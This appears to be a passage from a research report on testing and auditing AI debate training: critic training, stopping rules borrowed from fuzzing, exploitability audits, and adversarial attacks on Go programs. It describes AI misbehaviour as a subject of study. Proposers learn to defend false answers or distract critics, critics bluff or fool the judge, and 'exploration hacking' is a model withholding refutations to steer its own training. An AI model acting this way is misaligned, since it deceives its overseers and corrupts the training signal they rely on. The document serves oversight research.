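*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) found a larger gap in small models trained to correct planted errors in their own working. On multiplication, one model detected 83% of planted errors but only 20% of natural ones, which came from a copy trained on clean examples. The planted errors covered 99% of a sample of the natural ones, so a lack of variety in the planted errors did not cause the gap. These models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and learned by imitation, so a large critic trained by reinforcement learning might transfer better to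 natural errors.

Models can also learn to spot signs that a flaw was planted. *RXSynth* (2026) asked models to tell buggy methods from repaired ones. Always picking the longer version as the repaired one gave the correct answer 84.7% of the time. Without this length cue, two small models trained on synthetic bugs fell to roughly chance accuracy, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed above 94%.

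Planted errors can, however, look realistic to people. In *SWE-Synth* (2025), experienced programmers told real bugs from synthetic ones with only 55% accuracy, and *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) found no evidence that experts could reliably tell them apart. Models may still find planted errors easier than real ones.

A good planted error affects the rest of the solution. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) has a model insert a mistake and then update every later calculation so that the argument stays consistent. In the letters problem, for example, one could change the k + 2 possible orders in the correct solution to k + 1, forgetting that the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch. The total becomes 448 + 128 = 576. To refute 576, a critic has to consider when letter 9 arrived and when the secretary typed it, which is very close to what it needs to refute the answer 128. If the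 planted error only changed the final 704 to 714, the critic would learn only to check sums.

### Rewarding flaws that a tool can confirm

In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reward a critic for naming a flaw only when an outside tool confirms it. They tested the method on short biographies and programming problems.

1. A model writes ten biographies of each person, or eight programs for each problem.
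2. A critic, which starts from the same model, names one likely flaw in each answer. In a biography, it gives a false claim and the number of the sentence that makes it. For a program, it gives an input on which the program should fail.
3. A tool checks the flaw. For a biography, it confirms that the sentence makes the claim and compares the claim with Wikipedia. For a program, it runs the input through both the program and a reference solution and compares the outputs.
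4. If the flaw is real, the critic scores 1 and the writer 0. Otherwise the scores are reversed.
5. The writer trains on pairs of answers, one that passed and one that failed. To train the critic, the method samples two to four flaws per answer and pairs real ones with false ones.

RLAC raised the share of correct facts from 65.3% to 88.9% when an eight-billion-parameter model wrote eight-sentence biographies. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% and needed 439,000 checks, compared with 77,000 for RLAC. On programming, RLAC raised the average score across several benchmarks only from 55.1 to 56.6, while the best rival method reached 55.9 using about 11 times as many problems.

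Training the critic along with the writer helped. When Wu and colleagues froze the critic in the programming runs, the share of its tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, as the writer learned to evade the critic's most common tests. With a frozen critic, the biography writer avoided refutation by stating fewer facts. The tool also has to be reliable. When they replaced its results with random labels, the share of correct facts fell slightly below its starting level.

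As with proof search in Lean, a trainer can search widely for refutations without rewarding the critic for claiming flaws that don't exist, but the critic has no success to learn from until it identifies a real flaw.

On the letters problem, the critic would submit only a typing order for a program to check, so "5, 9, 2" would score 1 and a quibble about wording would score 0. A critic trained this way on thousands of counting problems might learn to try awkward cases and keep doing so in debates where no tool can check the result. It could also return to bluffing in those debates if the judge rewards it.

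### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose a team has 200 of its model's own wrong answers to practice questions, and has already confirmed that the judge rewards correct refutations. At the earlier estimate of 50 cents for 50 critiques, one pass over all the answers costs about $100, or more with hidden reasoning. The team should probably try the methods in this order:

1. Give the critic a private scratchpad, a code tool, and an instruction to look for cases the solution leaves out. This needs no training, and the letters problem would probably fall here.
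2. Sample several hundred more critiques, but only of the answers that are still unrefuted, and have a person or a program confirm the successes.
3. Try a strong model from another family on whatever remains. If 80 answers are left, 50 critiques of each cost about $40 at the same price.
4. Start training on questions where a tool can confirm the flaw, as in RLAC. This costs far more than sampling, but it is the only method here with good evidence from a critic that trains against an adapting opponent.
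5. Add hints for the answers that still have no refutation. The other family's refutations are the cheapest source. If people have to write hints for 50 answers and take 50 minutes over each, that is about 42 hours of work.
6. Plant errors only where the model's own mistakes are too few or too alike, and keep some natural errors aside to test whether the skill transfers.
7. Leave tree search and evolved strategies until last. Both need many more samples and some way of picking winners, and neither has yet been shown to find refutations that ordinary sampling misses.

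For questions that no tool can check, such as whether a historical argument is sound, the code tool and the fourth step do not apply. Hints then become the main way to teach the critic something new, so the money is better spent on people who can write them.

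## Deciding when to stop searching

Some wrong answers will probably remain unrefuted however a team allocates its budget. Suppose a critic has written 3,000 critiques of the 128 solution to the letters problem without refuting it. The trainer has to decide whether to keep sampling and how strongly the failure supports 128. Software testers and mathematicians have the same problem, because a program that passes every test may still contain a bug, and a conjecture without a known counterexample may still be false.

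### What 3,000 failures rule out

If each critique independently has probability *p* of finding a refutation, the chance that 3,000 critiques all miss it is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 0.001, so after 3,000 misses the trainer can be 95% confident that *p* is below about 0.001. More generally, if all *n* critiques miss, the 95% upper limit on *p* is about 3/*n*.

That result is fairly weak, since a training run that samples 12,800 critiques of one answer would still produce a refutation that common about a dozen times. To be 95% confident that such a run has at most a 5% chance of sampling the refutation, the trainer would need to sample about 750,000 critiques without finding it. At the earlier price of one cent per critique, that would cost $7,500 for one answer.

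The limit also assumes that the same critic wrote every critique, using the same prompt and judging the same answer. If the 3,000 critiques cover 60 answers with 50 each, the limit for any one answer is 5.8%. If the grader misses half of the correct refutations, the limit for all 3,000 critiques doubles to 0.2%.

A large sample can also contain few serious attempts. QuickCheck, a testing tool for the programming language Haskell, checks whether a program has a stated property by trying 100 random inputs by default. Claessen and Hughes (2000) used it to test a function that inserts a number into a sorted list. The function passed all 100 tests, but only 19 of them used a list with more than one element, because the tool had discarded random lists that were out of order, leaving mostly very short ones. An incorrect function could easily have passed. They fixed this by generating sorted lists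 directly.

Critiques need the same check. If only 19% of the 3,000 critiques build a concrete case, the trainer has 570 real attempts, and the limit for critiques of that type is about 0.5%. Telling the critic to build a case every time would make better use of the next 3,000 critiques.

### Fuzzing and code coverage

Fuzzing tests software by running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. The simplest fuzzers generate each input without learning from earlier ones. Greybox fuzzers record code coverage, meaning which parts of the program each input reaches. They keep any input that reaches new code and mutate it, making small random changes to produce more inputs.

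Suppose a program crashes only on the four characters "bug!" and checks them one at a time. A random four-byte input triggers the crash about once in 4.3 billion tries. A greybox fuzzer detects when an input passes another check, keeps that input, and changes one byte of it at a time. Each of the four checks takes about 1,024 tries, so the fuzzer finds the crash after about 4,100 tries.

A critic could gain just as much by revising near misses. In the earlier example, a refutation of 128 needs three habits that each appear in 2% of critiques, so independent sampling takes 125,000 critiques on average. If the trainer keeps the first critique with one habit, has the critic revise it until a second appears, and does the same for the third, the search takes about 150 critiques. This assumes the trainer can recognise a near miss and revising a critique doesn't spoil the parts that were already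 right.

In formal mathematics, a program can sometimes recognise when a failed attempt is partly right. Li and colleagues created false claims by removing an assumption from a true theorem. Any counterexample must violate the missing assumption, because the original theorem covers every case that satisfies it. For example, no even number greater than 2 is prime. If "greater than 2" is removed, the claim becomes false, and its counterexample can't be greater than 2. The model could earn some reward for showing that the assumption was violated, even when it failed to prove the rest. The check is imperfect, because Lean confirms only that some number violates the assumption, and that number may not be the one the model proposed.

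### What could count as coverage in a debate

The simplest substitute for code coverage is to record which steps of a solution the critics have attacked and ask for critiques of the others. But the 128 solution has only a few steps, so critics would soon cover them all, perhaps with nothing better than quibbles. Its error is also an omission, which critics could miss even after attacking every step. Code coverage has a similar weakness, because a tester can run every line of a program and never notice that the code for some situation is missing.

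A second option is to count the kinds of flaw that critics allege, using the grouping method described earlier. This would at least separate complaints about the empty pile from complaints about when letter 9 arrives.

On the letters problem, the best measure is probably the set of cases that critics have tried. Each case specifies which letters remain at lunch and when letter 9 arrives. If all 3,000 critiques put letter 9 on the pile before lunch, tabulating them will show that none tried a later arrival. For a historical or legal argument, though, nobody can list the possible cases in advance.

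The judge's confidence is a convenient fourth measure because it needs no extra work, but keeping and revising the critiques that lower it would find weaknesses in the judge at least as efficiently as it would find refutations. Rewarding any of these measures would be risky, as with the bonus for distinct arguments, so it is safer to use them only to choose which critiques to revise.

### Estimating what remains undiscovered

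Böhme (2018) pointed out in *STADS* that software testers face the same problem as ecologists, who catch insects, count the species, and estimate how many species remain unseen. In fuzzing, each input corresponds to an insect and each path through the program corresponds to a species.

The simplest way to estimate the chance that the next critique will allege a new kind of flaw is the Good–Turing estimate, which divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of critiques. Suppose critics have written 2,000 critiques, each alleging one kind of flaw, and six kinds have appeared only once. If we imagine each critique in turn as the last one written, exactly six would have introduced a new kind. The chance that the next critique introduces a new kind is therefore about 6/2,000, or 0.3%.

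Böhme ran a greybox fuzzer on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library, for a week.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input finds a new path | 1 in 142,000 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |
| Estimated share of reachable paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

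The time since the last discovery is a poor guide to when to stop. After 24 hours it was much shorter than it had been earlier, even though new paths had become about nine times rarer. A trainer shouldn't stop just because the last few hundred critiques contained nothing new, or continue just because the last one did.

The estimated share in the bottom row, which also uses the number of paths seen exactly twice, was somewhat optimistic. The 24-hour figure implies a total of about 5,200 paths, but by the end of the week the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths and no crashes.

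Böhme uses the chance of a new path as an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals a first bug, since that input would also count as something new. The rule of thumb for failures gives a tighter limit. In the debate example, 2,000 critiques without a refutation put the probability of finding one on the next critique below 0.15%, half the Good–Turing figure. The Good–Turing estimate is more useful for judging whether the critic is running out of new kinds of objection. At 0.3%, the trainer can expect a new kind after about 330 more critiques, though it may well be another quibble.

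Later work corrected the estimate in two directions. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, showed that it is too high when testers count pieces of code instead of whole paths, because one input can reach hundreds of new pieces together. In one run, 425 pieces of code had appeared exactly once, but they formed only 59 groups that had appeared together. When the fuzzer tried as many inputs again, 58 of the new inputs reached new code, close to the 59 predicted by counting groups. On the database program SQLite, the chance of reaching new code fell below 1 in 1,000 after about 6 minutes. The corrected estimate fell that far in 7 minutes, while the older one took almost six hours.

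The same correction applies to critiques that raise several objections. If three of the six rare kinds of flaw came from one critique, only four critiques raised a rare kind, and the estimate falls from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The other error is more dangerous because it makes testers stop too early. Both estimates assume that the chance of finding each thing stays fixed, but a greybox fuzzer gets better at finding things as it keeps useful inputs. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this adaptive bias and propose estimators that allow for it. One of them counts only what the fuzzer has seen since it last kept a new input. In Böhme's 2018 data, the fuzzer was forecast after ten minutes to cover 71.7% of the image library's code by the fifteenth minute, but it covered 83.3%.

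A critic in training changes much more than a fuzzer does. If training on other questions teaches it to check when things arrive, an estimate from last week's samples is a poor guide to what it would write today.

### How a proposer can defeat the estimates

A proposer learns to give whatever answers the critic fails to refute, whereas an image library doesn't change in response to the fuzzer. Suppose 1,000 false answers each have a refutation that appears in 0.12% of critiques. After 3,000 critiques of each answer, about 27 answers will remain unrefuted by chance. The trainer would conclude with 95% confidence that the refutation rate for each of these is below 0.1%, and would be wrong about all 27. If the proposer has learned to prefer unrefuted answers, it will give these.

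The proposer can also make the search look more complete by presenting its answer in a way that distracts the critics. Suppose it adds a vaguely worded sentence to the 128 solution, and nearly every critic attacks that sentence. The refutation and other unusual objections then become rarer, so the Good–Turing estimate falls.

A trainer can avoid the first problem by freezing the proposer, choosing the answers to test, and only then sampling new critiques of them. For the second, the trainer can have another model restate the solution in plain words before the critic reads it. Even with both precautions, the search doesn't test answers that the proposer learns to give later, so the trainer has to repeat it after further training.

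### The rising price of the next discovery

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how discoveries grow with computing power. They ran two popular greybox fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. Twice as many machines found the same bugs twice as fast, but finding more bugs in the same time took exponentially more machines, for example twice as many for each additional bug.

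They simulated the thousands of machines rather than running them. To simulate twice as many, they halved the time at which each discovery occurred, which assumes that machines share their finds instantly and without overhead. Real machines would do worse. The pattern closely fitted most of the programs, but not all. On the network tool Wireshark, going from eight machines to 64 covered no additional code. On the XML library libxml2, discoveries suddenly sped up, and a three-month run showed two separate phases of steady growth. A search that seems exhausted can therefore occasionally start making discoveries again.

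The pattern makes sense if some bugs are much rarer than others. Suppose a trainer has 200 wrong answers in five groups of 40. The critic's chance of refuting an answer with a single critique is 1 in 10 in the first group and falls tenfold with each group, reaching 1 in 100,000 in the fifth. The trainer samples further critiques only for still-unrefuted answers, and each critique costs one cent.

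| Total critiques per answer | Answers refuted so far | Cost of this stage, at most | Cost per new refutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 58 | $100 | $2 |
| 500 | 98 | $640 | $16 |
| 5,000 | 137 | $4,600 | $116 |
| 50,000 | 175 | $28,000 | $740 |

Each stage refutes about 40 more answers, but each refutation takes roughly seven times as many critiques as in the stage before. The real distribution of difficulty could make this increase smaller or larger. A trainer can find out by plotting the number of refuted answers after 50, 100, 200 and 400 critiques.

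### Searching for counterexamples to theorems

Isabelle is a proof checker like Lean. People often try to prove statements that are false because of a typo or a missing assumption, so Isabelle has tools that look for counterexamples. Blanchette, Bulwahn and Nipkow's *Automatic Proof and Disproof in Isabelle/HOL* describes Nitpick, which searches small cases systematically, and a version of QuickCheck, which tries random values.

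Nitpick searches for a counterexample to a statement by translating the search into a problem about true-or-false variables and passing it to a solver. It limits the number of objects to keep the problem finite, then gradually raises the limit. In *Nitpick*, Blanchette and Nipkow used the tool to check whether a hotel's key-card system could let a guest into someone else's room. They restricted the search to one room and two guests, and within seconds the tool found a sequence of check-ins that let a guest into the other's room.

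Shrinking would also work well for the letters problem. With three letters, and letter 2 already typed, the 128 solution's method gives two afternoon orders: 3 alone, and 3 then 1. Listing every possibility gives five, because the secretary may also type nothing, 1 alone, or 1 then 3. A critic that checks this small version is very unlikely to miss the error, and the order 1 then 3 shows that letter 9 need not come first in the original problem.

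Blanchette and Nipkow also measured how often a search fails when a statement is false. They randomly altered theorems from 20 areas, which made nearly all of them false, and gave each tool ten seconds per statement, though more time would have made little difference. Nitpick found definite counterexamples to 163 of 200 altered statements about functions, but to only 26 of 200 from a collection that relies on real-number arithmetic.

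These success rates determine how strongly a failed search supports a statement. Suppose a statement has a 50% chance of being false before the search. If the search catches 163 in 200 false statements, a failure lowers that chance to about 16%. If it catches 26 in 200, a failure lowers the chance only to about 47%, which is almost no evidence that the statement is true.

Before relying on a failed search, a debate trainer should measure how often the search finds errors by running exactly the same search on practice answers known to be wrong, on questions as similar as possible to the real ones. This check is probably more informative than any formula based on the failed search alone, because it includes errors that the critic can't find at all. *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) notes that a fuzzer can't find bugs in code it can't reach, and that nobody has a general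 way to decide which code that is.

Searching can still find errors after a statement appears settled. Nitpick found counterexamples to five formulas that other automatic provers had "proved", which exposed three bugs in those provers. A trainer should therefore also search for refutations of some answers that the judge confidently accepted.

### AI provers that look for proofs and disproofs

Some recent AI provers try to either prove or disprove a statement. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) lets a language model keep working on a Lean file until it submits a proof or, where the task allows, a disproof. Lean checks whichever is submitted. The prompt includes a warning not to conclude that a statement is false just because the model can't prove it.

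With this system, GPT-5.6 Sol proved eight of 236 statements listed as open problems. It also found short disproofs of several others because their Lean translations contained mistakes. The formal version of the Poincaré conjecture, for example, lacked an assumption. Most of the 236 remained undecided, even though the model could work on a single problem for days.

Other systems do not clearly separate false statements from failed searches. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) tells its model to answer "UNPROVABLE" once it has confirmed that a statement is wrong, but that answer is unverified unless the model also supplies a disproof. *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025) stops after 16 attempts and records a failure, whether the statement is false or just hard to prove. Debate trainers can easily make the opposite mistake by recording every unrefuted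 answer as correct. Marking these answers as undecided would be more accurate.

### A stopping rule for debate

All these tools have an exact test of success, but in debate the trainer usually relies on a person or a model to recognise a refutation. Either can make mistakes, so a wider search produces more false alarms, and checking them can soon take more work than the sampling.

Fuzzing's stopping rules are still useful. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues give the example of stopping when a fuzzer finds fewer than ten new branches of code in 15 minutes. For a critic, it makes more sense to compare the cost of finding the next refutation by sampling with the cost of getting it another way. If a person earning $100 an hour needs 50 minutes to write a hint, each hint costs about $83. In the example with 200 answers, hints become cheaper than more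 sampling between 500 and 5,000 critiques per answer, if the person can find the error.

On questions where nobody can write a hint, the trainer can stop when the budget runs out or when the same search stops finding new refutations of practice answers. The record for each unrefuted answer should include the number of critiques, the prompt, the critic's version, and the search's success rate on those practice answers. A later team can then tell whether a stronger critic justifies reopening the question.

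## Testing trained debaters with new opponents

Sampling from an existing critic finds only refutations that it already writes occasionally. A more demanding test is to freeze one trained debater and train a new opponent rewarded only for beating it.

### Exploitability and NashConv

A debater's exploitability is how much better a best-responding opponent would do against it than its current opponent does. NashConv is the sum of what each side could gain by switching to its best response while the other stays fixed. It is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else.

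In the letters problem, suppose the proposer always answers 128 and the critic always quibbles. With the votes assumed earlier, the critic earns 0.10. Switching to "5, 9, 2" would earn it the full 1, a gain of 0.90. The proposer would gain nothing by switching, so NashConv, the sum of the two gains, is 0.90. Some papers report half of this sum, here 0.45, as the pair's exploitability.

Under optimal play the critic would earn 0.15, so 0.05 of the 0.90 gain comes from the old critic doing worse than it should and 0.85 from the proposer's bad answer. On real questions nobody knows what optimal play would earn, so a trainer can measure the total gain but can't divide it between these two causes.

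### Why a trained attacker gives only a lower bound

Finding the exact best response to a proposer would require checking every possible critique. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) train an approximate best response instead. Freezing one player turns the game into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem for the other.

The true best response does at least as well as any critic that training produces, so if a new critic gains 0.27, the proposer's exploitability is at least 0.27, apart from sampling error. If the new critic gains nothing, the proposer may be sound, or the critic may have failed to learn.

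Timbers and colleagues saw both outcomes. In two small games where they could compute the exact answer, their neural network attackers achieved 86% and 94% of the possible gain against a player that moved at random. In chess, an attacker learned to beat a program saved after 50,000 training steps, but attackers failed against versions saved after 100,000 steps or more. Timbers and colleagues suspect that these attackers never won a game and so had nothing to learn from. Even with search, the chess program could not beat the chess engine Stockfish above level 5, so better opponents almost certainly existed, but training had not found them. A critic whose critiques all lose would also have nothing to learn from.

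A strong critic trained elsewhere is a poor substitute for one trained against the proposer being tested. In a simplified poker game, a nearly optimal player won only about 30% of what it could have won from a weak opponent, because it played safely instead of exploiting the opponent's mistakes.

### Two audits

The first audit trains a new critic against the frozen proposer.

1. Give the new critic its own copy of the weights, so that training it can't change the proposer's answers.
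2. Start one critic from the starting model and another from the trained critic. The trained critic argues better, but training may have made the missing refutation even rarer.
3. Train both with the judge, word limit and instructions of the original run.
4. Compare the proposer's win rates against the old and new critics, on the questions used in the audit and on fresh ones.

A fall only on the audit's own questions suggests the critic has learned replies to particular answers. If the fall also occurs on new questions, the critic has learned something more general, which could be a useful habit or a trick that fools the judge.

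Kenton and colleagues came close to this audit when they trained critics against a frozen proposer. But the proposer was Gemini 2.5 Flash without debate training, so the experiment did not test which false answers a debate-trained proposer could defend successfully.

The second audit trains a new liar against the frozen critic. Instructing a model to lie is not enough. Kenton and colleagues told proposers to answer wrongly, but the proposers learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems. The trainer should use questions with known answers and reward the liar only when it wins with a wrong answer.

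Suppose 10% of the liar's false answers win at first and 45% win after training. For each winning lie, the trainer can show the judge a correct refutation. If the judge accepts it, the critic missed an argument that would have worked. If the judge rejects it, a better critic would not have helped.

A weak critic matters even if the trainer keeps only the proposer's answers. The current proposer may be honest on some questions only because it hasn't tried the lies that would win. UK AISI plans to continue debate training during deployment, which would give the proposer time to find those lies.

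*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* proposes a pre-deployment audit that takes fewer resources. The trainer checks whether the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. Both checks are worth doing first, but neither can reveal a refutation that the current critic doesn't write.

### When the win rate falls from 62% to 35%

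Suppose a frozen proposer answers 1,000 questions, 400 correctly and 600 wrongly. It wins 62% of its debates against the old critic and 35% against a new one. This 27-point fall far exceeds the sampling error of about four points, but the new critic could have caused it either by refuting wrong answers or by fooling the judge. These invented results show how many debates the proposer wins in each case.

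| | Old critic | New critic that refutes | New critic that fools the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 right answers | 340 | 330 | 190 |
| 600 wrong answers | 280 | 20 | 160 |
| Total | 620 | 350 | 350 |

In the middle column, almost all of the fall comes from wrong answers that used to win. In the last column, 150 of the 270 lost debates involve right answers, so the judge has become less accurate. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which Kenton and colleagues use to compare verdicts with the truth, rises from 0.39 to 0.81 in the middle column and falls to 0.21 in the last.

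The old results also limit how far correct refutations could lower the win rate. Only 280 wrong answers had won, so the limit is 28 points. If the win rate had fallen by 40 points, at least 12 of those points would have come from right answers losing.

Someone still has to read the critiques, because a critic could produce the results in the middle column without a single refutation. It might recognise wrong answers without being able to explain why they are wrong, and bluff only against those. Suppose the trainer reads 50 of the debates in which a wrong answer that used to win now loses, and 40 contain a correct refutation. The share among all such debates is then probably between 66% and 90%. The trainer can search the critiques saved from the original run to see whether these refutations appeared there.

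On questions without known answers, the trainer has to rely on reading the debates, so it is safer to run the audit first on practice questions that resemble the real ones and to include a proposer with a known weakness. If the new critic can't learn to refute a copy of the model trained to answer 128, its failure against the real proposer is little evidence that no refutation exists.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

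The best evidence on what such audits find comes from Go. KataGo, an open-source program trained by self-play, plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) trained attackers against frozen copies of it. The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position to predict its replies, but they could not see its weights. An untrained attacker would lose every game to the final version, so each attacker started against early versions and moved on to later ones as it improved.

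Their first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. After the researchers stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, this attacker lost all 1,000 test games. They then trained a second attacker against the patched program. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

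KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where this attack was under way. The retrained program won all 50 games in one test against the original ring attacker. After further training, the attacker won 47% of its games against the retrained program, even when that program searched heavily.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One of these alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The table includes results from both papers. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo considers before each move. The last column compares the attacker's training compute with that of the program it attacked.

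| KataGo's defence | Attack | KataGo's search | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Early pass | None | 99.9% | 0.13% |
| None | Ring | 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 14% |
| Practice on ring positions | Giving away two stones | 512 visits | 91% | 6% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, by a separate attacker | 512 visits | 81% | Under 5% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, by the ninth attacker | 65,536 visits | 42% | 26% |

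The two-stone attack exposed a new kind of weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives the attacker two stones and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. Practice on ring positions did not reliably stop ring attacks either. A May 2024 version, trained on still more ring positions, lost 56% of games to another ring attacker at 65,536 visits.

More search helps but does not stop the attacks. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work from the research non-profit FAR.AI, reports that one attacker's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% at 4,096 visits to 27% at 65,536. The nine rounds of training also made the system harder to beat when it searched heavily. The separate attacker in the table won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, and its progress had levelled off.

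The nine-round experiment is the most relevant to debate. With moderate search, each new defender usually beat every attacker from earlier rounds, so the last defender would have looked safe in a test against old opponents. But a new attacker trained only against that defender beat it.

Some attackers also failed for reasons unrelated to the defence. Three of the nine did fairly badly against the defenders they had trained to beat, but the ninth attacker beat all the defenders, including those three. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the three attackers had become stuck in training. An audit that relied on one of those three attackers would have wrongly passed the defender.

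### What the Go results say about self-play

Self-play can produce a superhuman player that still has a weakness that is easy to exploit repeatedly. Ordinary ratings would not reveal it, because the attackers that exploit it play so badly that human amateurs beat them. Players had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before their attacks.

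The cause is less certain. Tseng and colleagues suspected KataGo's type of neural network, so they trained a Go program with a vision transformer instead. A ring attacker beat the new program in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The researchers now think self-play is a likely cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may have little incentive to explore and may settle at a local equilibrium. Their experiment makes the original network design an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a weakness of deep learning in general.

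The comparison with debate is limited because a Go attacker leads its opponent into strange positions over many moves, while the critic in a short debate replies to an answer the proposer has already written. The Go results are therefore closer to the second audit, in which a liar leads the critic into unfamiliar arguments. Go also has exact rules for deciding the winner, whereas a debate attacker can win by fooling the judge. This probably makes a fall in the trained debater's win rate easier to produce and harder to interpret.

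These results still give good reason to doubt a debate run whose rewards have levelled off, even if matches between its saved versions show no weakness.

### Exploration guarantees

UK AISI's safety case needs exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that training has not missed arguments that would earn high reward. A model might also deliberately withhold a refutation to keep training from reinforcing it, which UK AISI calls exploration hacking.

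UK AISI lists six early ideas and strongly expects that new methods for examining a model's internals will be necessary. Published experiments come close to two of the six.

**Further training against a frozen proposer.** This audit is the same as the first, except that UK AISI would continue training the existing critic. A critic that has learned to avoid an argument, or rarely writes it, may keep missing it, so training a new critic is a stronger test. The frozen-proposer runs by Kenton and colleagues are the closest debate experiment to this audit.

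**Best-of-N sampling from a trusted model.** If the best of many critiques from a trusted model lowers the proposer's win rate from 62% to 45%, the trained critic missed at least 17 points of reward. This is again only a lower bound, since the trusted model may also fail to find the refutation that the trained critic missed. Arcadia Alignment's experiments used best-of-N to imitate debate training, not to check a model already trained that way.

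A second model would estimate how much reward further exploration could earn. It would presumably learn from past discoveries, so it might do well on familiar kinds of refutation but badly on kinds that no critic has written.

Researchers could try to estimate from a model's internal workings whether it stopped improving because it reached equilibrium or because it failed to explore. This would address the central question directly, but it would require understanding large models much better than a reward curve allows.

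**Perturbing the weights.** Researchers would look for extra training data with an unusually large effect on reward. If a few examples about when letter 9 arrives would greatly improve the critic, training has probably missed something. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes a related test of whether performance that seems to have converged survives small changes to the weights. Pfau, of UK AISI, said the theory was still far from providing training methods that guarantee this.

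Researchers could build models that deliberately avoid exploration and test whether particular techniques force them to explore. Success would make deliberate avoidance less worrying, but it would provide little evidence about refutations that go undiscovered only because they are rare.

Pfau also suggested searching for nearby inputs on which an apparently well-behaved model would behave badly. For a debater, such an input could be a slightly reworded question that it answers falsely. An efficient search would probably need access to the model's internals.

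UK AISI points out that if the reward is bad, more exploration won't necessarily produce better results.

### What a report on trained debaters should disclose

A claim that a debater "withstood attack" means little without details of the attack. Anyone publishing such a result should state at least the following.

- **The attacker's budget.** The report should give the training compute, also as a share of the debater's own, and the number of debates. Some successful Go attacks took 14% or 26%, so a failed attack at 1% would be weak evidence. The right share for debate may be very different. If the attacker used as much compute as the original run, its success may only show that more training helps.
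- **The starting points.** Tseng and colleagues started some attackers from an early version of Wang and colleagues' attacker, before it had learned the ring attack, to encourage different strategies. One of these found the two-stone attack. For debate, the report should say whether each attacker began as the starting model, the trained critic or a model from another family, and what hints or examples it received.
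- **The number of attempts, including failures.** If a third of attackers get stuck, as in the nine-round Go experiment, a single failed attempt says little. Three would all get stuck only about 4% of the time if their failures were independent, but attackers that share a starting point may well get stuck for the same reason.
- **Results by type of question.** Suppose a new critic lowers the proposer's win rate by four points over 1,000 questions. The fall could be 40 points on 100 counting problems and zero on everything else. For each type, the report should list right and wrong answers separately and say how many of the winning critiques a person confirmed as correct refutations.
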